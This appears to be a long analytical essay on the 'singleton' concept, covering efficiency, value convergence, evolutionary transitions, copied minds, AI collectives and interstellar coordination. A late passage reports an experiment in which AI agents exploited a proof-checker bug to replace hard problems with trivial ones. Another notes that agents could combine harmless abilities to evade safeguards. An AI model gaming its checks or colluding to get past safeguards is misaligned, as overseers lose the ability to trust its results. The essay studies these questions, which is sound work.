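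By November, Bostrom had shifted his emphasis to global efficiency, though he admitted in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (1998) that he was still looking for a really good definition. He wrote that the concept did not imply "a unity of mind", because a singleton could contain many independent human minds. It was incompatible with Hanson's race to colonise space, however, because that race was wasteful. Bostrom said that the singleton hypothesis did not specify what the world would be efficient at. A singleton could adopt any of a large number of goals, including letting everybody pursue their own goals without coercion.

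In his reply, Hanson (1998) thought that Bostrom was describing what economists call Pareto optimality. One could then describe the world as optimising something rather than as a set of agents in conflict. A more exact version of this idea is that any efficient agreement maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, at least when the parties have the same beliefs and accept lotteries.

Bostrom's two messages are hard to combine. A tooth-and-claw ecology may suit a ruler who likes watching it, but most of its inhabitants would presumably be better off if they all stopped fighting. Whether such a world is efficient therefore depends on whose preferences count. If only the supreme power's preferences count, it is efficient whenever it gets what it wants, so efficiency requires little beyond supremacy. If everyone's preferences count, few governments have ever been efficient.

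### Six meanings and six cases

The word "harmony" could refer to at least six different conditions:

- **Shared final goals.** All the parts want the same outcome for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else.
- **No open conflict.** No part uses force against another.
- **No unused mutual gains.** No available change would make some part better off without making another worse off. This is Pareto efficiency.
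- **No gain from defection.** No part could do better by breaking the arrangement at the others' expense, and neither could a coalition of parts. An equilibrium guards only against parties that depart alone.
- **Joint response.** When something new happens, the parts settle on one policy and follow it.
- **Willing acceptance.** The parts accept the arrangement for some reason other than fear of what would happen to them if they refused.

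A close family may meet all six, so they are easy to confuse, but in less happy cases a group can meet some without the others. In the table, the identical copies share an unselfish goal, such as curing a disease, and do not care which of them achieves it. The civilisations that never communicate are too far apart for anything to pass between them.

| Case | Shared final goals | No open conflict | No unused mutual gains | No gain from defection | Joint response | Willing acceptance |
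|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship obeyed from fear | No | Yes | Possibly | Depends on the army | Yes | No |
| Armed rivals bound by treaty | No | Yes | No | Yes, while deterrence works | No | Grudging |
| Market under property law | No | Yes | Only in ideal conditions | No, since cartels gain | No | Varies |
| Identical copies | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes | Only with a procedure | Yes |
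| Civilisations with the same values that never communicate | Yes | Yes | Yes, as none are possible | Yes | No | Nothing to accept |
| Republic with hostile parties | No | Yes, if politics stays peaceful | Rarely | Depends on the courts and army | Yes, if the losers comply | Of the rules, not the results |

The joint-response test fits Bostrom's clearest examples best. The dictatorship and the republic pass it, and he counts both as possible singletons. The rivals with a treaty fail it, and he expects such rivals to need an enforcement agency that would itself be a singleton. The shared-goals test fits badly because it excludes both the dictatorship and the republic. The absence of open conflict is almost useless as a test because all six cases can pass it.

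The market comes close to harmony in one respect. Economists can prove that trading leaves no mutual gains unused if every trader is well informed, nobody is large enough to set prices, and no trade harms a bystander. Real markets fall short of this when, for example, a factory pollutes somebody else's river. Even in a market that works well, a few large sellers could raise their profits by forming a cartel. Technically Exists' *Outlining the opposite of a singleton* (2018), a blog post about the levels at which agents can exist, allows that an economy may coordinate its members too loosely to form a higher-level agency. A body's cells do form one, presumably because they act more for the whole than traders do. A healthy cell does not keep dividing for its own benefit, whereas a trader is free to pursue private gain.

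Copies of one agent can agree about ends and still leave a good deal undecided. Like the AI agents that all chose the same site, ten copies who want to put out two fires may all run to the same one, so they need some way to divide the work, even if it is only a list of names. If their goal were selfish, such as becoming king, their similarity could make them enemies, because each copy would want the throne for himself.

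In his note, Bostrom counts cultures that share the same values as one agency, but he also allows for separate singletons too far apart to affect one another. The civilisations that never communicate would therefore seem to be both one agency and two if they have the same values. The best way to reconcile these claims is to say that a singleton's domain extends only as far as its parts can reach. But then shared values cannot be enough to unify the parts, since the civilisations have the same values whether or not they are in contact.

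Whether a world republic passes the tests depends most on how people behave. In the discussion below *Singleton*, a commenter objects that a single government would turn conflicts between states into conflicts between interest groups inside one state. Citing existing civil wars, terrorism, and ethnic and religious violence, the commenter concludes that a world government would not reduce war to a problem anybody has already solved. The warning is fair, because a world republic would have a more varied population than any country has now, but it doesn't show that nothing would change. Hostile parties in a working republic can settle disputes through votes, courts and police, which hostile states mostly lack. If the losers of an election took up arms, the republic would immediately fail the tests of conflict, unused gains and defection, and it could soon fail the test of joint response too.

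Acceptance is also harder to judge than the table suggests. When Bostrom described his singleton on the mailing list, another member, Peter McCluskey, proposed calling it a "noncoercive world government", though he thought the phrase sounded odd because it would be difficult to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires at once. Bostrom answered that being free of coercion is different from having all one's desires satisfied. He imagined a singleton that made it physically impossible for people whose minds run on computers to injure one another or steal. A would-be thief in that world would be frustrated but not threatened. Nobody would have asked for her consent, however, so a world without coercion could still include people who never accepted its rules.

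### The dictatorship that wastes nothing

Even a dictatorship can be Pareto efficient. Suppose a ruler and two subjects share 100 units of food, and each wants as much as possible. The ruler keeps 98 and gives each subject 1. The subjects may be miserable, but the arrangement is efficient because giving them more would leave the ruler with less. Pareto efficiency requires only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, so it places no limit on how unequal the shares may be.

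However, a ruler who depends on fear usually has to spend resources to maintain it. Suppose he spends 20 of the 100 units on walls and cameras, leaving 78 for himself and 1 for each of his two subjects. Without the walls and cameras, he could keep 88 and give each subject 6, so all three would gain. But the subjects might then overthrow him and take 50 each. They would like to promise not to, but he has no reason to believe them.

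The fearful dictatorship is efficient if one counts only deals that the parties could enforce, because they cannot enforce the deal that would improve on it. But by the same standard, an arms race would be efficient too. Two nuclear rivals who cannot verify disarmament have no enforceable way to improve on mutual armament, so Bostrom's main example of a coordination failure would no longer count as a failure. If one instead counts every physically possible arrangement, the arms race is wasteful, as it should be, but so is nearly every government, because governments spend money on police, courts and prisons that more trustworthy citizens would not need.

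The same difficulty affects the "replicator world" that Technically Exists proposes as the rough opposite of a singleton. The highest-level agents in that world all care only about reproducing. They multiply until they need every resource to stay alive, so more for one means less for another, and the world can then look Pareto efficient. But the post explains that no replicator can invest in research that takes time to produce benefits, because rivals would seize the resources first. If all the replicators could set some resources aside for research, they might learn to support a larger population and all have more descendants. The replicator world is therefore inefficient only if one counts an agreement that its inhabitants have no way to make.

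Timing also matters. Bostrom says a singleton created before a technological breakthrough could have shared the benefits more fairly. Suppose two states are equally likely to gain a decisive lead. The winner would get 10 and the loser nothing, whereas sharing would give each 7, because the first few units matter most. Before the breakthrough, each state expects only 5 from the race, so both would gain by agreeing to share. Once one state has won, it would lose 3 by sharing, so sharing no longer benefits both. A world could therefore pass the efficiency test every day after the breakthrough even though its states had missed their most valuable bargain.

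### Is the world already a singleton?

A definition that covers dictators, republics and moral codes may be too broad. This complaint appeared in 2008 in the comments on Yudkowsky's post "Singletons Rule OK". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later reprinted the post without most of the comments.

Yudkowsky's examples of a singleton included a superintelligent machine with technology that it shared with nobody, a federal world government with its own military, and an operating system for the whole galaxy, with a master account that 80% of the population could control by voting. He feared that without a singleton, many agents who could each attack any other would spend enormous resources on defence and race one another for what was left. He also feared that a sadist could own a distant star system, defend it against all rescuers, and torture the minds he kept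 there.

A commenter named Russell answered that stopping the sadist didn't require a singleton, because a hundred concerned neighbours could force him to stop by aiming lasers powered by their stars at him. Another commenter, Carl, replied that Bostrom's own examples of a singleton included a broadly shared moral code with provisions for spreading and defending it. Carl also doubted that the neighbours would keep the code. If punishing others put colonists at a disadvantage, evolution would favour those who left it to somebody else.

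Russell replied that if the word was that broad, "we are already in a singleton", and he didn't expect anyone to object to keeping that feature of the present world. He added that the neighbours might recover the resources they spent on punishing the sadist by seizing some of the sadist's property. He also thought that colonists might fill the reachable universe in too few generations for much evolution. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know what was happening inside the star system. Russell said that a healthy society could require verifiable accounts of how its members used their resources, and that a project of that size would leave traces with suppliers.

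Russell's conclusion follows from Carl's summary of the concept, but Carl left out Bostrom's condition that a shared code must coordinate the behaviour of world society. If a shared code with some enforcement were enough, the world would already qualify, because almost every society condemns murder, teaches its children to condemn it, and punishes murderers. This shared ban doesn't meet Bostrom's condition, since states that all forbid murder still build weapons against one another and deplete the same oceans.

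The neighbours with lasers would be a closer case. They respond together to the sadist, and perhaps they would do the same to anybody as bad. But if one of them farmed animals that half of the others regarded as victims, fifty neighbours might aim their lasers at the farmer while the other fifty aimed at the first fifty. If the neighbours agreed only about the worst crimes, they would have no common policy on the rest, so they would need a procedure for deciding which cases justify force.

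Technically Exists also has the problem of breadth, because it treats any organisation made up of agents as a higher-level agent. By that definition, the founding of the United Nations in 1945 would have made its member states parts of a larger agent, so they would no longer be agents at the highest level. That seems wrong, since the strongest states can ignore the United Nations. The post suggests a remedy when it says that some coordination is too loose to create a new agent, but this would have to apply to organisations as well as economies, and the post does not say how tight the coordination must be.

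A broad definition of a singleton is a problem because some claims about singletons are specific. Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would have no neighbours. This is plausible for a world government, but much less so for a moral code shared by 200 countries, where people can still move from a badly run country to a better one. A broad definition would also make the singleton hypothesis much less interesting. If the world is already a singleton, the prediction that it will become one has come true, and nobody needs to prepare for it.

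### Will the parts come to want the same things?

If people's values converged, several kinds of harmony would be easier to achieve. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines a demanding form of convergence, in which most people with power come to understand accurately what makes the future good and are strongly motivated to pursue it. They would want whatever is best, and would change their aims if they learned they had been wrong. Some readers of the drafts thought this convergence so likely that even a world dictator would probably end up creating an excellent future. If so, the choice between a dictatorship and a republic would matter much less.

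Forethought presents three main arguments for optimism about convergence. First, people with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Second, attitudes to slavery, democracy and the status of women have moved in a similar direction in many countries, and most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic. Third, machines far more intelligent than people could correct factual errors and faulty reasoning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the task, so better thinkers might settle questions that humans have failed to settle.

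Forethought finds these arguments weak. People agree about health partly because it is useful for almost any purpose. A person who values only pleasure and a person who values only the satisfaction of preferences will both want to cure diseases. But they may disagree once they have done so and have the technology to pursue their ideals exactly. The first may aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the second would find almost worthless because it leaves hardly any preferences to satisfy.

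People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Much of the agreement that optimists cite may have similar causes, such as conquest, trade and the wish to avoid social disapproval. Forethought adds that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who start from the same place will be close together after ten metres whichever way each one goes, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Future people may also alter their own minds and consult differently trained machines, which would give them more ways to diverge.

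The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing steers them. Optimists think that argument and evidence would steer people toward the same moral views, as they lead scientists who began with different theories to the same one. Forethought accepts that better reasoning would remove many factual and logical mistakes, but denies that it must lead people with different moral starting points to agree. So the dispute is largely about whether there is anything like scientific evidence for values that would make people converge. Present agreement about values cannot settle this, because both sides can explain it.

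Only some of Forethought's objections count against a singleton. Forethought asks whether people will converge on the right values, while Bostrom's convergent cultures need only share the same values. A world united around a terrible mistake would fail Forethought's standard and could still be a singleton. Pressure to conform is also a fairly good way to make people alike, even though it is a poor guide to moral truth. But the prediction that reflection will make people's values diverge counts against both kinds of convergence.

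A shared wish to do whatever is best would not give people a common policy. Two people with that wish might disagree about whether it is good to create more happy lives, and so about whether to settle a new planet. They would still need a procedure for deciding what to do. Forethought thinks that if very good futures are hard to reach, the most likely route to one is partial agreement combined with trade or compromise. The parts would then coordinate because they had bargained well, and their remaining differences would matter less.

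### One agent, many agents, or a matter of degree

Another exchange about the concept took place under an online forum post that modelled civilisations expanding at close to the speed of light. The writer who proposed the model disliked the word "singleton" and preferred to describe a specific way things could go wrong, because this makes it clearer what kind of coordination would prevent it. The other participant liked the concept and asked what was wrong with it.

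The first writer answered that the distinction between one agent and several depends more on how we imagine a system than on the system itself. Human civilisation consists of minds with much more communication and coordination within them than between them. The writer argued that this pattern is an accident of evolution and that technology will probably change it. But communication among the parts of a future civilisation will still be imperfect, as it is even within a single human mind.

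The participant who replied accepted the point and, to save the concept, tentatively suggested two definitions based on outcomes. In the first, a singleton rules the future to the extent that no forces push the future towards results that nobody wants. In the second, a singleton is any situation in which outcomes are on or near the Pareto frontier.

The first writer is right that perfect unity cannot be the standard for being one agent, since no human being would meet it. But how quickly two parts of a system exchange information and how often they follow the same plan are matters of fact. So the difference between one agent and many is not only in how we imagine them, even though we choose where to draw the line.

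The problem with the proposed fix is that it replaces a claim about who decides with a claim about how well things go, and the two can differ as soon as circumstances change. It would count the dictatorship that keeps 98 units of food as a singleton, which Bostrom would accept. But it would also count any group of independent powers that happened to reach an efficient result, like those that left the extra fish in the sea through mutual deterrence alone. And a world government that made a few serious mistakes would start to lose its status as a singleton, even if nobody could resist it.

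Most of the six conditions come in degrees. A world can leave a tenth or nine-tenths of its possible gains unused, and a government may have the willing acceptance of most citizens or only a few. The EA Forum entry on singletons allows for this by requiring humanity to behave only "roughly" like a coherent agent. Supremacy is closer to all or nothing, because either there is a second power within reach that can defy the first or there isn't. "Singleton" may sound like a sharp category because it refers to the number of powers at the top, even though each power can be more or less unified.

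A small change in degree can nevertheless have a very large effect. Suppose a civilisation will face 100 dangers, each of which will destroy it unless its parts respond together, and suppose that they succeed with the same probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance that the civilisation survives all of them is

p¹⁰⁰

If p is 95%, the civilisation has less than a 1% chance of surviving. If p is 99%, the chance is about 37%, and if p is 99.9%, it is about 90%. The parts do not become one agent at any particular point, but most of the change in the chance of survival happens between 95% and 99.9%. Sometimes behaviour does switch at a definite point. In the fishery, for example, restraint could last only once inspectors caught enough of the breaches.

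The reason for asking therefore affects which condition to use and where to draw the line. Someone who wants to know whether humanity will survive will care most about a joint response to deadly threats, and little about whether people obey cheerfully. An economist interested in waste will look for unused gains. Willing acceptance matters to someone assigning blame for what a world order does, because subjects who obeyed at gunpoint are less responsible than citizens who voted for the policy. The essay *Singleton* separates some of these questions. It calls a world government acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy of today, but it counts even an unacceptable tyranny as a singleton.

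In Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, Yudkowsky says that a satisfactory future needs, if not a singleton, then "certain stable global properties", strong enough to prevent the waste of resources and the torture of captive minds. Somebody who wants only these results can ask whether they will last without deciding how many agents there are. But people will invent new weapons and new ways to hide prisoners, so rules written for the old ones will stop working. To keep the properties stable, somebody would have to notice the change and revise the rules everywhere, including in places whose owners object. The neighbours could do this only if they could make decisions that bound all of them, so lasting results may require a joint response.

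## Can the whole stay one agent over time and distance?

A world that can respond jointly to danger today may lose that ability later. A rival may emerge beyond its reach, or its own members may change until they no longer want to act together. Bostrom therefore requires a stable alliance to be free of internal challenges as well as outside competitors, for a reason he takes from the theory of evolution.

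### Selection moves up a level

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom imagines people who have moved their minds onto computers and can copy themselves. Some of them hire specialised software for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result could be a rich and complex society with nobody conscious in it. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but have no time for humour, love or play. Bostrom calls agents who keep their consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic".

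Individuals can't prevent this by abstaining, because those who don't abstain will multiply faster. To stop ruthless competitors from arising at all, society would have to foresee every effect of learning, enhancement and new combinations of mental parts, or forbid change altogether. Some people alive now would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. Bostrom concludes that society would have to change which kinds of agent thrive, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising eudaemonic minds.

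A single country that did this would fall behind countries that didn't. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one grows by 3% a year while the other restrains its most ruthless firms and grows by 2%. After 500 years, the first is about 130 times as large. The restrained country has controlled selection among its own inhabitants, but selection now acts among countries and favours those without restraint. If it foresees this, it may drop its policy long before the gap becomes large. Bostrom thinks the whole process could be quick if minds can copy themselves in minutes.

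A singleton has no rival that could outgrow it, so it can survive even if it is less productive than it might be. But it still contains firms, provinces and sects that compete with one another. If one of them found a way to grow much faster than the rest, it could eventually overturn the constitution, and the world would again have competing powers. A singleton that controlled its borders perfectly but ignored its own economy would only postpone this. Bostrom expects it to need separate tax codes for different kinds of agent, and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds.

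The argument is conditional, since Bostrom does not claim to know that unrestrained competition would destroy what people value. The step from slower growth to defeat also assumes that a larger power can take what a smaller one has. If defence took few enough resources, the restrained country could survive, though its share of a growing world would shrink. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the others would use up resources that could have supported better lives, but it would not be extinction.

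### Three ways to stop the drift

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

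Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but do harm in the long run. With strong multilateral coordination, separate states could agree to avoid them. With a strong defensive advantage, each community could live as it liked without fear of conquest, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

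If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no coordination, given no government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who put these at 50%, 60% and 70% would have to accept a probability of at least 21% for an evolutionary future, leaving aside the chance of extinction. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might fail to use its power or might not last. Assadi notes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time life on Earth has left. He does not defend any particular numbers, but argues that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

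Assadi's examples suggest that strong multilateral coordination need not be a singleton. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and each moved along one spot every day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. States similarly agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Both groups coordinated without being able to settle every other dispute among their members.

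Stopping competitive drift for good is a much larger task, because nobody knows in advance which practice will next bring an advantage. If states could reliably limit each new practice, even against members that expected to gain from it, they would have the joint response that distinguishes Bostrom's clearest examples. They would then fit his description of a stable alliance of leading powers. Assadi admits that the boundary may be fuzzy. He is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, and says a similar worldwide confederation would raise the same doubt.

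New technology might make such coordination easier. States could place large sums in escrow as security for keeping a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But joint engineering requires trust too. In a 2015 programming contest with a nuclear disarmament theme, the winner wrote innocent-looking inspection software that would accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes.

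### How bodies and colonies stay whole

Evolution has repeatedly merged competing units into one. Single cells joined to form bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies with a queen and workers. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, the parts can then reproduce only within the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each part. This is the reverse of Bostrom's worry, since selection on the whole makes the parts more cooperative.

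The first question for a biologist is why a cell or an insect would give up its own offspring. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, answers with Hamilton's rule. Helping relatives spreads a helper's genes if

b × r(sibling) > c × r(offspring)

where b is the number of extra siblings it helps to raise, c is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and r measures how closely it is related to each. In a body that grows from one cell, both values of r are 1. In an insect family with one faithful pair of parents, both average ½. In either case, helping pays whenever b is larger than c.

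But equal values of r do not make a family as united as a body. The cells of a young body are genetically identical, so no decision puts their interests in conflict. Members of an insect family can still disagree about who should replace the founding queen and whose sons the colony should raise. Worker ants, bees and wasps can often lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is ½ and to a brother only ¼, so she gains by laying. But if the queen has mated with many males, most of the other workers are half-sisters, and a worker's relatedness to a half-sister's son is only ⅛. Each worker therefore does best if she lays eggs and no other worker does. Honeybee workers eat one another's eggs, which biologists call worker policing, and the queen remains the mother of nearly all the males. Policing needs no central command, and it works even though each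 worker would prefer an exception for herself.

Ignorance can also prevent conflict within a group. In a colony whose queen has mated several times, each worker has both full sisters and half-sisters, and would gain by raising only her full sisters as new queens. Workers don't do this, because they can't tell full sisters from half-sisters.

Bodies need policing too, since cells mutate as they divide. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation between cells. Cancer cells multiply without limit, don't die when they should, stop doing their specialised work, take more than their share of resources by drawing blood vessels towards themselves, and destroy the tissue around them. Bodies defend themselves with several overlapping checks on cell division, and with mechanisms that make a cell kill itself if it starts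 to multiply when it shouldn't.

*The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* describes cancer cells that stop cooperating with the body and begin to cooperate with one another, though in theory some of them could then cheat on the rest. A successful faction in a singleton might likewise be highly united.

Size alone does not seem to make unity impossible. Whales and elephants have far more cells than mice, and their cells divide over many more years, yet they get less cancer than you would expect from those differences. Researchers found no malignant tumours in more than 380 examinations of dead naked mole rats from laboratory colonies.

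#### Where the comparison with states fails

Large animals owe their encouraging record against cancer to natural selection, which could not improve a world state in the same way. Whales with poor defences against cancer left fewer young, so later generations inherited better ones. A singleton has no others of its kind within reach. This frees it from competition, but it also means there is no population of worlds in which selection could favour the well-policed ones. Its institutions would have to work without that kind of trial and error, or learn from failures in their own provinces.

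Unlike cells in a body, people can also reproduce without help from the whole. Refugees, for example, have children after their government has collapsed. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* defines a transition strictly, as a process after which units that once reproduced independently no longer can, and by that definition no state has completed one. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry did include the move from primate to human societies in their list of transitions, and *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023) finds that human cooperation shares division of labour, communication and mutual dependence with multicellular life.

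Jacobus Boomsma, whose work Bourke reviews, argues that new organisms arise only from closed groups, which admit no new genes after a single founding pair has committed for life, and never from open societies whose members can find mates outside. He thinks conflict and policing played almost no part in the origin of bodies and colonies and affected only their later refinement. Bourke agrees about bodies but not about insect colonies. If Boomsma is right, worker policing shows how to keep an existing union together but not how to form one from strangers.

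The closest precedent for a union of unrelated members is the complex cell, which began when one microbe engulfed another of a different kind. The engulfed microbe became entirely enclosed and could reproduce only along with its host. Few states would agree to such dependence. A world as unified as a body would also have lost much of what Bostrom wanted to protect, because people value a state only as far as it serves its members, and a body can kill its cells for its own good.

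### Minds that are willing to be deleted

Copied minds would resemble cells more closely than people do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, computer models of particular human brains detailed enough to do those people's work. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. Most people would object to being deleted, but an emulation that identified with the whole lineage, or cared enough about its cause, might treat deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. A group of such emulations would be a superorganism, like Bostrom's clan of copies, and Shulman expects competition to favour it over emulations that want to survive individually.

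The advantage could extend to war. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals each facing a 90% chance of death would hold back. A superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies, so it might consider the strike worthwhile.

The superorganism could also use saved copies to defend against internal challenges. It could test one version thoroughly, staff its army, police and civil service with copies of it, and replace each copy before experience changed its loyalties. Shulman points out that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

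Even superorganisms that distrust each other could use this method by contributing members to joint inspection teams. The teams would work inside software that all sides could examine, and they would send only short, public messages. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier state would erase any military secrets they had learned. Shulman thinks scaling up these arrangements could produce a singleton. Its members would keep separate aims and watch each other, so it would resemble a policed insect colony more than a body.

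The first assumption, that copies will side with one another, is the weak point because copies with selfish goals could become rivals. Shulman answers that an emulation who cared equally about all her future copies would have reason to train them to care about one another. That seems plausible for a carefully chosen founder, but less so for a population copied from whoever was most productive.

### Command or market among AI systems

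AI systems may not need to imitate human brains to form a collective. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, discusses how a group of systems, each of roughly human ability, might become more capable than any large human organisation. It uses List and Pettit's idea of a group agent and suggests that a fully automated corporation could be one.

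In a decentralised collective, agents with their own incentives would trade, and auctions and prices would coordinate them. The system might solve problems that none of its members understood, but by most of the tests applied to the grain market, it would not be a single agent. A centralised collective could consist of copies of one system that exchange information very quickly. Human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive can talk to only a few people, whereas an AI chief executive might talk to every employee.

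*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) is more sceptical of central control. It argues that a single agent cannot practically manage all interactions in a large system, because the workload grows too fast, one fault can stop the whole system, and messages take too long. Copying the central agent would help with the first two problems, but the copies would then have to stay in agreement. Genewein and colleagues do not expect either form to prevail everywhere. They leave open which form arises in which circumstances, and how much a collective of near-identical systems gains from its size.

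They also describe an experiment that resembles worker policing without the power to punish. A group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents then denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. But they had no means of penalising the cheats or reaching the experimenters, who thought that such means could have contained the problem.

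Cheats may also be hard to recognise one at a time. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that several AI agents could combine abilities that are harmless separately to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. An inspector who tested each agent alone would find nothing wrong.

### Institutions built to last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that a policed collective of AI systems could hold to one purpose for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They call a feature of the future "locked in" when few of its previously possible outcomes still have a real chance of happening.

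Past regimes fell because foreign powers invaded them, rulers died and left successors with other ideas, new technology favoured new values, or soldiers or crowds rebelled. A world institution run by loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies, no ageing officials and no soldiers who might change sides. It could store its aims as minds able to judge new cases, which would preserve far more than a written constitution does.

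Computers can protect such a record by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that most of them are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001%. An institution could treat decisions the same way, by waking many unused copies of its original judges, briefing each one differently, and comparing their answers.

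Majority voting helps only if the errors are independent. If every copy would abandon the original aims after hearing the same argument, having a thousand copies is no safer than having one. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that less-informed copies could supervise the better-informed ones, or that the institution could avoid any subject that caused trouble. In the extreme, it could stop philosophical inquiry and technological progress. That might keep its aims fixed, but it would also create the fossilised society that Bostrom hoped a singleton could avoid.

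The case rests on large assumptions. People must learn to give AI systems the intended goals and confirm that the systems have them, which nobody can yet do reliably. Those who hold a large majority of the world's economic and military power must agree to set up the institution, or one group must already dominate. The institution must then stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, since complete stagnation would be enough. They are less sure that AI systems' values would never drift, though they know of no convincing objection. Over longer periods, the most likely exception to stability is an encounter with a stronger alien civilisation. Usable energy will also run out eventually, which sets another limit.

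A stable republic could resist coups and lock in its system of elections while still letting voters change its policies. It would have to protect elections from tampering by the officials who count the votes, and protect voters from manipulation by the machines that inform them.

### Waiting for an answer from the stars

Everything so far assumes the parts can consult one another in time to act. The nearest star beyond the sun is about 4.25 light-years away, and no signal travels faster than light, so a question and its answer would take about 8.5 years. Finnveden and colleagues cite Robin Hanson's suggestion that a typical emulation might live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, which would make every delay feel a thousand times longer to it.

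| Distance | Question and answer | As it would feel to a mind running 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| The far side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | 4 to 31 days |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |
| Across the Milky Way | About 200,000 years | About 200 million years |

Whether the whole stays one agent depends on how long its parts need to consult compared with how fast events move. A government on Earth could command a colony on Mars in most emergencies, but not one at another star, where a war might begin and end before the first report reached Earth.

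Unity at that distance has to come from a policy the parts agreed on before they separated. Suppose settlers from Earth and from the colony could both reach the same empty stars. If the policy gives odd-numbered stars in a shared catalogue to Earth and even-numbered ones to the colony, the two will never claim the same star, even without exchanging messages. The policy can also specify how each side should respond to events, such as the arrival of an alien probe. Each side then acts on what it alone has seen, and can predict how the other would act in its place.

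Keeping the colony to the policy is harder. Bostrom suggests that a singleton should give all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and require them to pass this desire on. Its tests of loyalty would improve with technology, so the chance of defection would approach zero. It could also delay settlement until it had the means to do this.

A chance that approaches zero is not quite enough. Suppose the chance that a loyal colony defects is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance that it is still loyal after n generations is

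1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

which also approaches zero, so the colony will almost certainly defect in the end. If the chances fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of permanent loyalty never drops below one half. The safeguards therefore have to improve quickly, and more quickly still if each colony founds others.

Loyal parts can also disagree. Suppose the colony discovers a cheap weapon that could destroy a planet, and the founders' policy does not mention it. The colony bans it. A year later Earth makes the same discovery and, having seen signs of an alien fleet, starts to build the weapon. For several years they follow opposite policies without knowing it, although both are pursuing the same aims. Identical judges would not prevent this, because they would be judging different evidence. A vote would take almost 13 years if Earth sent the question,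 waited for the colony's votes and then sent the result. Finnveden and colleagues propose that separated civilisations fix procedures in advance for settling such differences when they meet. Those procedures would end the disagreement, but only after each side had acted on its own view.

Earth and the colony are still one decision-maker on matters that the founders foresaw or that can wait a decade, because they have a standing procedure and follow one answer, as Pettit's account of a group agent requires. On sudden and unforeseen matters, they are two decision-makers with the same values. Which description matters more depends on the dangers they face. Earth could not quickly put down a revolt 4.25 light-years away, so it would be supreme only as long as the colony's built-in loyalty lasted.

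A policy that nobody could ever amend would raise a further doubt about whether the whole is still one agent. The founders would have made one decision, and their descendants would carry it out for a million years without making any at the highest level. Bostrom's definition requires a single decision-making agency, which suggests something that can still make decisions. A policy that the two systems could revise together, even if they could vote only once every 13 years, would fit that definition better than one they could never change.

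Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have cut each small cluster of galaxies off from all the others. No cluster could then invade, outgrow or help another, so the defensive advantage Assadi describes would be complete. On Bostrom's account, a civilisation that had filled several clusters under one policy would then become several singletons, even if they all kept that policy unchanged.
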